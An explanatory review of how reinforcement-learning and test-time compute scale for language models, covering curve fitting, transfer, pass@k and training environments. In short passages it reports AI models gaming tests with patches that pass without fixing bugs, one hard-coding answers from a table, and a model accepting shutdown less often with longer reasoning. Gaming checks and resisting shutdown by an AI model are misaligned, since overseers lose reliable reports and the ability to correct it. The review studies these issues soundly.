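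R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, since the fraction equals 1/2 when C = C_mid. B sets how steep the rise is. If p is the share of the gain made so far, the formula is equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (C/C_mid)^B.

At ten times C_mid, a model with B = 1 has made 91% of its gain, and a model with B = 2 has made 99%.

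To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues tried every ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 values of C_mid, and found the best B for each pair. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, because scores rise quickly there before settling onto the curve. This left few points to fit, with only about 75 usable evaluations even in the largest run.

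A power law like those used for pretraining did badly on the same data. When the team fitted one to the largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual scores levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas agree when C is much larger than C_mid, where the sigmoid becomes approximately A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B. A power law can therefore estimate the ceiling from data late in a run, but developers need the forecast earlier.

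### How well the extrapolations held

The researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it on two long runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. Later scores in both runs followed the extrapolated curve closely.

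Khatri and colleagues' appendices indicate how precise their forecasts are, though they don't give a single figure for the gap between forecast and result. The fitted ceilings of three independent ScaleRL runs varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team treats differences of less than 0.02 between recipes as noise. Refitting the 8-billion-parameter model's curve to the entire run raised its ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655.

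These errors are small, but the runs had made most of their gains before the forecast began. The published constants for the 8-billion-parameter model (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply that it had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The total gain cannot exceed 0.645, so the curve rises by at most 0.03 over the forecast range. Assuming that the score would stay the same would have been almost as accurate. Scout's test was a little harder, because its curve went from 90% to 98% of the total gain, a rise of at most 0.06. The tests do show that a sigmoid fit can predict when a run is about to level off, which the power law got badly wrong.

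Both forecasts also extend a single run, by factors of 2 and 2.8. The starting model, problems and training settings stay the same, and any early luck in the run, good or bad, carries over into the part being forecast. Pretraining forecasts cover separate models, each trained from scratch, and the Delphi forecast was for a model with over 300 times the compute of any in the fit. Planning the next generation of RL requires a forecast closer to the pretraining kind. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, well beyond the range of either RL forecast.

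### What raises the ceiling and what changes the speed

The sigmoid is perhaps more useful for comparing training recipes than for predicting a final score, because it separates how good a model can get from how quickly it gets there.

The most striking example is numerical precision. Large RL systems use one program to write answers and another to update the model. In the ScaleRL setup, 64 GPUs wrote answers and 16 did the updates. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio between them, so small rounding errors can distort the update. Using 32-bit arithmetic for the model's last layer in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

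The loss function also affected the ceiling. One popular choice, DAPO, limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and its ceiling depended on that limit. Two alternatives, CISPO and GSPO, reached substantially higher ceilings and were much less sensitive to their settings. It also helped to drop problems on which all answers received the same reward and to retire problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

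Other choices mainly affected speed. They included how to average the loss over answers of different lengths, how to normalize the advantages, and whether to penalize long answers. Sending each update to the answer-writing GPUs without waiting for a whole batch to finish made training much faster by reducing idle time. The paper's summary lists this as a change in speed, but according to one of its appendices it also affects the ceiling.

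The table gives the fitted constants for four versions of ScaleRL.

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: batch size 768, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches raise the performance ceiling but slow progress toward it. By 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 93% of its total gain, while the run with longer answers has made only 44%. A developer who compared the two at that point would probably choose the standard run, which has the lower ceiling. A fitted curve is very useful in this case, even with an error of 0.01 or 0.02.

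The effects of individual choices don't simply add up, though. When the team started from the complete recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, all the ceilings were within the 0.02 margin of each other. Going back to lower precision or to DAPO made little difference to the 8-billion model's ceiling. The precision fix still helped on Scout, which is partly why the team kept it. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 came from applying the fix to a weaker recipe, so another developer shouldn't expect the same gain. The early comparisons were also short, often 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours with the first 1,500 left out, so their ceilings are extrapolations.

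### A sigmoid or a straight line?

Many RL runs stop well before they level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that a ceiling cannot be estimated reliably from such runs, and use a log-linear law instead:

R(C) = R_ref + S·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R_ref is the score at a chosen reference compute C_ref, and S is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. They derive this from the sigmoid by taking its tangent at the reference point. In the notation above, the tangent's slope is

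S = B·ln(10)·(A − R₀)·p(1 − p).

The slope is greatest when p is 1/2 and shrinks towards zero near the start and the ceiling, so a line fitted to the middle of a run overestimates performance at the end.

Suppose the true curve is a sigmoid with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, and a developer fits a log-linear trend to the scores at 10,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
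|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.564 | 0.596 |
| Log-linear fit | 0.400 | 0.457 | 0.533 | 0.591 | 0.782 |
| Error | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.19 |

Between the two fitted points, the curves differ by less than 0.01, too little to notice in a noisy run. At 100,000 GPU-hours, twice the compute of the last fitted point, the line is only 0.03 too high. It passes the true ceiling at about 112,000 GPU-hours, and at a million it is 0.19 too high. A test at twice the compute therefore does little to distinguish the two laws, but the difference matters a great deal to a developer planning a tenfold increase.

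Even the error of 0.03 is substantial when expressed in compute. On the true curve, reaching 0.591 takes more than 420,000 GPU-hours, over four times the straight-line estimate.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws on real training runs. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each step used 512 problems with 16 answers each. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute. Their tests included MATH500 and two years of the AIME competition for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding and ACPBench for planning.

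Over the first 200 steps, the straight-line and sigmoid fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, which one fit better depended on the training problems. The run trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly along the straight line. The run with added coding problems started to level off, and the sigmoid was closer on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, while the line increasingly overestimated the scores. Coding problems made up less than a tenth of the second run's training set, so it would have been hard to choose the right law in advance.

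Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for the average over all five benchmarks. They were more erratic for coding and planning, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to noise in RL training. Their test is stricter than that of Khatri and colleagues because it uses public benchmarks, which differ from the training set even when the subject is the same. Khatri and colleagues measured scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems.

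The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short forecasts. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, although the fitted part of the run had used only a few thousand. For the run with coding problems, the LiveCodeBench ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours but 38.0% with compute measured in steps. The model had already reached 36.7% by step 200, so the possible further gain was 11.8 points under the first fit and 1.3 under the second.

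Measuring training in steps instead of GPU-hours did not change the overall trend. The logarithm of GPU-hours rose almost linearly with the logarithm of steps, so a trend that is log-linear in one is also log-linear in the other. This is mildly reassuring about Meta's plots for Muse Spark, which count steps, though Muse Spark's answer lengths changed less steadily during training.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit so well. In their simplified model, RL shifts probability towards the valid strategies in a fixed set. Over a limited range, both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate the resulting scores, with an error that grows at most with the square of the range's width. Neither formula has to hold for a whole run, so a close fit to the early part is weak evidence about the rest.

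### Forecasts for a different model

A developer planning RL for a new model would like a forecast before the run starts, and therefore needs a law fitted to other models. The closest equivalent of a pretraining ladder comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each configuration three times. They modelled the error rate L, the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong, as

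log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

The slope k(N), where N is the number of parameters, measures how quickly errors fall as RL compute grows. It increases with model size but levels off towards a limit, K_max.

They fitted this to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the slope for the 72-billion model. The predicted line was close to the actual scores. For the base models, K_max was 0.152 and N₀ was 17.4 billion. With these constants, a tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 10% of a 7-billion model's errors, 20% of a 32-billion model's and 25% of a 72-billion model's. The same increase would remove no more than 30% of the errors of any model, however large.

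This is a forecast across models, but a modest one, because the 72-billion-parameter model is only 2.25 times the size of the largest fitted one. It is also the only model in the family large enough to test whether the slope stops growing. The formula predicts how fast a model improves but not where it starts, because Tan and colleagues give no corresponding formula for E(N). Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same type of curve, but their K_max was between 0.07 and 0.09, little more than half as large, so a developer would have to refit the constants for each model family.

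A shortage of problems may hinder these forecasts less than a shortage of text hinders forecasts for pretraining. Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed and found no significant harm from repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times, but the model clearly overfitted at 100 repetitions.

Model size is only part of what a base model brings to RL. Shen and colleagues studied the effect of pretraining in a setting small enough to control, by training language models on chess games and then using RL on chess puzzles. They covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length and fitted

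R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where C is RL compute, L_pt is pretraining loss and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at a reference RL compute of 10^20 FLOP, and g gives the slope. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more tokens improved faster.

To test the law, the team left out all runs of one model size at a time, refitted everything to the remaining runs and predicted the missing ones. The typical error was 0.013 to 0.017 for models with 20, 50 and 200 million parameters, but about three times as high, 0.048, for the largest model, which had 680 million. That last result matters most for planning because developers usually forecast larger models from smaller ones. The team treats 0.048 as the minimum error to expect beyond the sizes it measured.

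The ceiling also depended on pretraining. Only the 20-million-parameter runs went on long enough to show a ceiling, and the team estimates that larger models would need about ten times more RL compute per run to do so. Across ten versions of the 20-million-parameter model with different amounts of pretraining, the ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher for versions with a lower pretraining loss. If the same is true of frontier models, a ceiling measured on one base model may be of very little use for predicting the next model's ceiling. In a smaller mathematics experiment with 14 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model, those with longer pretraining also did better after RL.

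Much longer extrapolations exist, but they are for game-playing agents. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained separate agents at several compute budgets on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. They tested their fitted scaling laws at ten times the compute, then used them to configure a run at a hundred times the compute.

The forecasts worked for Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, but not for the games' own average scores. The size of a game's rewards may not reflect how much an agent has learned, so its average score can rise unevenly even when learning is steady. To calculate Elo for a single-player game, the team had every pair of agents play the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent wins about 78%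 of comparisons. Like smoother metrics in pretraining, Elo can reveal steady progress but doesn't show what share of tasks an agent will complete, because it only compares agents with each other.

Scaling was not fully regular even in these games. The best model size for Craftax did not grow steadily with compute, which Zheng and colleagues connect to interference between different parts of what an agent has to learn. They argue that we should not expect every RL environment to have scaling laws. A law that holds for mathematics problems may therefore have no counterpart for, say, a long office task with a vague goal.

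### When training becomes unstable

In all these formulas, more training raises the score, so neither the sigmoid nor the rising straight line can describe a run whose score starts to fall. This happens fairly often in RL. The baseline recipe of Khatri and colleagues broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000.

The team often traced the instability to answer length. During RL, a model's answers may grow until many hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. These cut-off answers are of little use for training, so the effective batch shrinks and the updates become noisier. With a batch size of 768, training typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers were cut off, and performance did not recover unless the team intervened. ScaleRL interrupts long reasoning by inserting a message that time is up and a request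 for a final answer. With this and its other changes, cut-off answers stayed below 5% for over 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model, and below 2% on Scout.

Runs using the GSPO loss sometimes collapsed partway through, and the team found no bug that could explain it. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. A failure that is recoverable on a small model may therefore not be on a large one, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use small RL runs to predict larger ones.

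Instability makes a fit unreliable because the scores before a collapse can look normal. A developer who fitted a curve to the first 3,000 GPU-hours of the baseline run would get a smooth curve and a plausible ceiling, with no sign that the model would never reach it. More points from before the collapse would make the curve look more certain without making the collapse easier to foresee. Adding points from after the collapse doesn't help either, because a formula that can only rise can fit the fall only as noise or as an early ceiling.

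This also limits the claim that RL scales predictably. Evidence from Khatri and colleagues supports their claim that stable, scalable recipes follow predictable curves. But a developer finds out whether a recipe is stable at 100,000 GPU-hours mainly by running it for that long. The forecast holds only if the recipe stays stable, and the curve doesn't show how likely that is.

The team recommends closely watching the share of cut-off answers, since a high share often came before a breakdown. If that share starts climbing towards 10%, a developer should stop relying on the fitted curve, however well it has matched the scores so far. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, was less informative. Two ScaleRL runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step, although one did much better on outside tests.

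## Do predicted reinforcement learning gains carry over to other tasks?

Even if an RL run stays stable, developers can usually use its curve to forecast scores only on problems like the ones in training. Khatri and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, tested on problems held out from their training collection. This shows that the model isn't just memorizing answers. But developers mostly use RL to make a model better at work it never trained on. They can't tell from the curve how the model will do in other subjects, on agent tasks that take hours, or on problems the base model almost never solves.

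### Transfer and forgetting

Cheng and colleagues gave a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, the same mathematics training as Qwen3-14B-Base and tested both on 18 benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores before and after RL.

| Benchmark | Qwen (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
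| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Scores on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics rose for one model and fell for the other, though a few of those changes were under one point. A developer who knew exactly how much mathematics would improve still couldn't have predicted whether planning would improve or decline. The models' starting points may explain some of this, since Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not. Both models also became less accurate at refusing harmful requests, which a developer couldn't have predicted from the mathematics results.

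Adding coding problems to the training set raised Qwen's CodeContests score to 30.2%, but its ToolUse score fell further, to 20.6%.

Models tend to lose less of their other skills with RL than with supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate worked solutions. Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score to 63%, compared with 33% with RL, but cut its IFEval score from 66% to 22%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL on mathematics preserved other skills better, although the gains outside mathematics were small.

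Agents can transfer well to new versions of the same task. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to search for facts in a fictional world, then tested them in a newly generated world of the same size with different facts. The agents scored as well there as in the original world at every level of difficulty.

Transfer to a different kind of task is harder to predict. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents trained on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, than agents trained on the more realistic ALFWorld. The amount of information an environment presents and the amount of planning it requires mattered more than its realism. How similar two tasks look is therefore a poor guide to transfer between them.

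The public evidence on long tasks is thin. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may degrade when they run on long ones. The essay takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, but acknowledges that it may be reading too much into the remark. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents and RL environments, sees some generalization but also "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells RL environments, so it benefits if customers believe they need many of them.

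### Does RL widen what a model can solve?

Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 26% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL model would solve only A.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own RL training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from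 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, they found at least one valid line of reasoning. Programming problems, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems it can solve.

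Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that RL can extend the limit if it continues long enough, especially on tasks where the base model starts out weak. Their recipe penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but regularly updates that copy so the model can keep changing. The second version of their model had 3,000 steps of RL, compared with 832 for one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested.

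Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The two teams share several members, which makes the mixed result more credible. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On some puzzles the gains lasted as the number of attempts grew, but on others RL only made the model more reliable. In a hard graph-colouring task, for example, RL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

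Luck affects these counts. If two models each have a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question, and each gets 8,192 attempts, the question will look like a gain 23% of the time and like a loss 23% of the time. But luck adds about equally to both counts, so it can't explain why there were 175 losses and only 48 gains.

More exploration during training seems to help. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps and resumed when they raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. RL can only reward answers that the model writes. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts include a right answer 15% of the time, and 512 attempts almost always do. A sigmoid fitted to the original run would have put the ceiling at this plateau, even though further gains were possible. A smaller increase may not be enough, since Yue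 and colleagues went from 8 attempts to 32 and the base model still solved more problems than the RL-trained one when both had many attempts at each.

### Reweighted strategies

Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides, depending on the task and the model.

| Model and task | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@1024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
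| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so the changes in pass@1024 there amount to two problems each. The gains are much larger on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base models rarely solve. The BoxNet gains fit ProRL's claim about tasks where the base model is weak, even though these models had trained only on mathematics.

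To see what had changed, the team compared how Qwen approached 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers per question from each model. A language model sorted the answers by strategy, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

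Many of the "absent" strategies behind that 12.7% may be ones that the base model uses occasionally. A strategy that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 answers.

The proposed explanation is that a model answers in two steps, first picking a strategy from a fixed set and then carrying it out. RL makes the model more likely to pick strategies that work on the training problems, and this carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. RL doesn't change the base model's relative preferences among those strategies.

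Suppose the base model uses strategy X 70% of the time, Y 28% and Z 2%, and only Y and Z work on the training problems. In the limit, RL removes X and leaves Y at 93% and Z at 7%, without teaching the model any new strategy. If the same preferences carry over to a new problem that only Z can solve, the model's chance of solving it in 16 attempts rises from 28% to 67%. If they carry over to a problem that needs X, the model fails every time.

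The theory accounts for the conflicting results, but it assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't settle whether RL can create new ones. It also isn't much use for forecasting yet, because a developer would need to know which strategies the training problems favour, which ones the new task needs, and how similar the two are to the model.

Other work also finds gains and losses within the same run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some became solvable for the first time, while a larger number stopped being solvable as training went on. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), such losses occur because learning hard problems makes the model forget easy ones. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of RL on a trillion-parameter base model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled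 off, while pass@1 kept rising.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so strictly speaking RL never makes an impossible answer possible. But for someone who asks a question once, going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two is in practice a new ability. For forecasting, it matters more that a rising pass@1 curve doesn't show which problems the model can no longer solve. Pass@16, which Meta used as a sign that Muse Spark had kept its variety, doesn't show this either. On AIME 2024, Qwen's RL version was still ahead of the base model at 256 attempts and fell behind only at 1,024.

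### Training environments as a hidden input

An RL environment consists of a simulated setting where a model can attempt a task repeatedly and a way to grade the result. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a PowerPoint clone with a grading rubric written by consultants and designers. Developers buy large numbers of these environments. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* lists 21 automatic graders and 37 datasets used to train a single model, Nemotron 3 Super, with RL.

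Curves that relate performance to compute hold the set of training environments fixed, but changing that set can matter as much as adding compute. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four agent benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains slowed after 500 environments and varied by task, with web search rising from 7% to 47% and a database task from 4.8% to 19.9%. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns between 50 and 85 environments, though its last increase was only ten environments.

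The variety of training problems can matter more than their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones across four task types. The smaller, more varied set gave better pass@10 on programming and better results on mathematics, which neither set covered.

A developer with too few tasks can repeat them to some extent with little harm, as Tan and colleagues found. But they compared repeated problems with fresh ones for the same amount of training, so their result doesn't show that more training keeps improving the model. In *EvoLM* (2025), an RL study of a one-billion-parameter model, gains levelled off after four to eight passes through the data, and pass@16 peaked earlier and then declined.

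Learning can also stall when the tasks become too easy for the model. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time and makes 16 attempts, all 16 succeed in 85% of cases, and with the usual method the model then learns nothing from them. The Ring-Zero team found that 67.6% of the mathematics problems it examined needed no more than about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and that too many easy problems stalled learning. It switched to harder problems after 2,800 steps, and scores kept rising. A forecast of that run would have needed to account for the supply of harder problems as well as the compute.

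For many kinds of work, suitable training tasks are hard to create. Dwarkesh Podcast argues that a task must be replayable as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can try to fix the same software bug in identical sandboxes, but they can't all test the checkout page of a real shop, so developers have to build a clone of it. Court cases and the founding of a company can't be replayed repeatedly.

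### When the reward is wrong

A grader can also reward the wrong thing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) asked language models to write software patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, and counted a patch only if it behaved differently from the real fix when run. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary training, because the models were told to cheat and could see the tests and part of the real fix. Even so, the same tests became less reliable as the model improved, and a compute curve assumes that they stay equally reliable throughout.

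Wrong fixes also turn up in real training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent, and whose code differed from the reference fix. A language model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One of these detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table.

How much this harms the trained model is unclear. Rajan makes no claim about it, but cites an experiment on simple Python problems in which leaky tests changed held-out scores by only 0.20 points. He also cites *Arctic-SWE*, which reports that stronger tests improved training on harder software tasks.

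Held-out problems from the same pool usually have the same weak tests, which is a problem for forecasting. Suppose a model's true success rate stays at 50% while the share of problems it passes by cheating grows from 2% to 10%. The measured score rises smoothly from 52% to 60%, and a sigmoid may fit it very well. Tests can also reject correct solutions, which would make a model's ceiling look lower than it is. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this flaw in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. A developer can catch both problems by scoring some held-out tasks with carefully checked tests that are never used as a reward, and fitting a separate curve to those scores.

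## Does more reasoning at answer time bring predictable gains?

After training, a developer can still raise a model's scores by letting it reason for longer, letting it attempt each problem repeatedly, or running several agents in parallel. With all three methods, each doubling of compute often brings about the same gain as the last, but only over a limited range. That range depends on the task and on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the published evidence also consists of curves that look smooth in hindsight, and there are few forecasts for compute budgets beyond those already tested.

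### Longer reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with RL to write out its reasoning before answering, and included the best-known early curve for test-time compute. o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute it used to reason, and a second plot showed the same pattern for training compute. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

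The compute axes have no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether ten more points took three times the compute or thirty. It is also unclear what the training axis measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers that it is probably not total training compute, because that would mean OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining. Outside testing gives a rough idea of how much compute o1 uses to reason. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, needed 70 hours to run o1 on 400 puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

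Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) adds that guessing many times with a weaker model produces similar straight lines, so the plot can't show how well o1 uses its compute. The essay also criticizes comparisons of o1 with its successor, o3, on ARC Prize's puzzles. The best o3 score was 88%, against 32% for o1, but the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. Since the two models were tested at ranges of compute that didn't overlap, nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the gain came from a better model. Forethought estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take about five years.

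### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More thinking can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on tasks built to find out when this happens. In "controlled" tests, they asked the models for a particular amount of thinking. In "natural" tests, they didn't mention length, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length of reasoning. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

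| Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Count two objects, ignoring irrelevant mathematics | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. With five distractions, R1 fell from 70% to 30% in natural tests. o3 was more stable. |
| Count two objects, ignoring irrelevant Python code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in controlled tests, while o3 improved and R1 barely changed. |
| Predict a student's grade from their habits | All three became less accurate in controlled tests, o3 the least. |
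| Solve logic puzzles with many linked clues | All three became less accurate in natural tests. Controlled results were mixed. |

The grade task shows one way this can happen. Hours of study were the best predictor of actual grades, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weak predictors. The problem largely went away when Opus 4 was given examples of other students with their grades.

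In natural tests, it is hard to tell cause from effect, because a model that is already confused may write more. R1's steep fall on the counting task appeared only in those tests. Opus 4 also did worse when asked to think for longer, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself hurt performance.

In a multiple-choice safety test that asked models how they felt about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted shutdown 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, while o3 went from 72% to 76%. The test measured the models' stated answers rather than their actions, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

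Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, and the models' accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning. The results therefore don't contradict o1's curve, but they do mean that a developer can't assume more reasoning will improve accuracy on another task just because it did on competition mathematics.

### Why length is a poor measure of effort

The number of reasoning tokens stops being a good measure of effort once training penalizes length, as Meta's did for Muse Spark. Suppose a model scores 60% with 10,000 tokens per answer, and after further RL with a length penalty it scores 65% with 4,000. These results come from different versions of the model, so plotting score against length would make shorter reasoning appear to help. The new version might score even higher if allowed 10,000 tokens.

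Comparing long and short answers can mislead even within one model. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so their long answers may be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped on every question. Asking for a certain length doesn't fully solve this, since Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the length they got.

Tokens also differ in how much compute they use. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the compute for one token as

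2 × (N + 2 × layers × width × context),

where N is the number of parameters and context is the number of tokens already in view. For an invented model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the first token takes about 1.6×10^10 FLOP. After 100,000 tokens, each new one takes more than four times as much. Doubling the length of a long answer can therefore much more than double its compute.

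A better plot gives each model its own curve of score against compute or money. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, describes two ways to reduce such a curve to a single number. The first is the score at which the curve levels off, which can't be reported if the curve never does. The second is the least compute or money needed to reach a chosen score, which has no finite value if the model can't reach that score.

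### Repeated attempts

The curve for repeated attempts is the easiest to explain. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. A problem with p = 0.5 is almost certainly solved within ten attempts, and further attempts add almost nothing. But scores on whole benchmarks keep rising for thousands of attempts, because benchmarks mix easy problems with hard ones that take many more attempts to solve.

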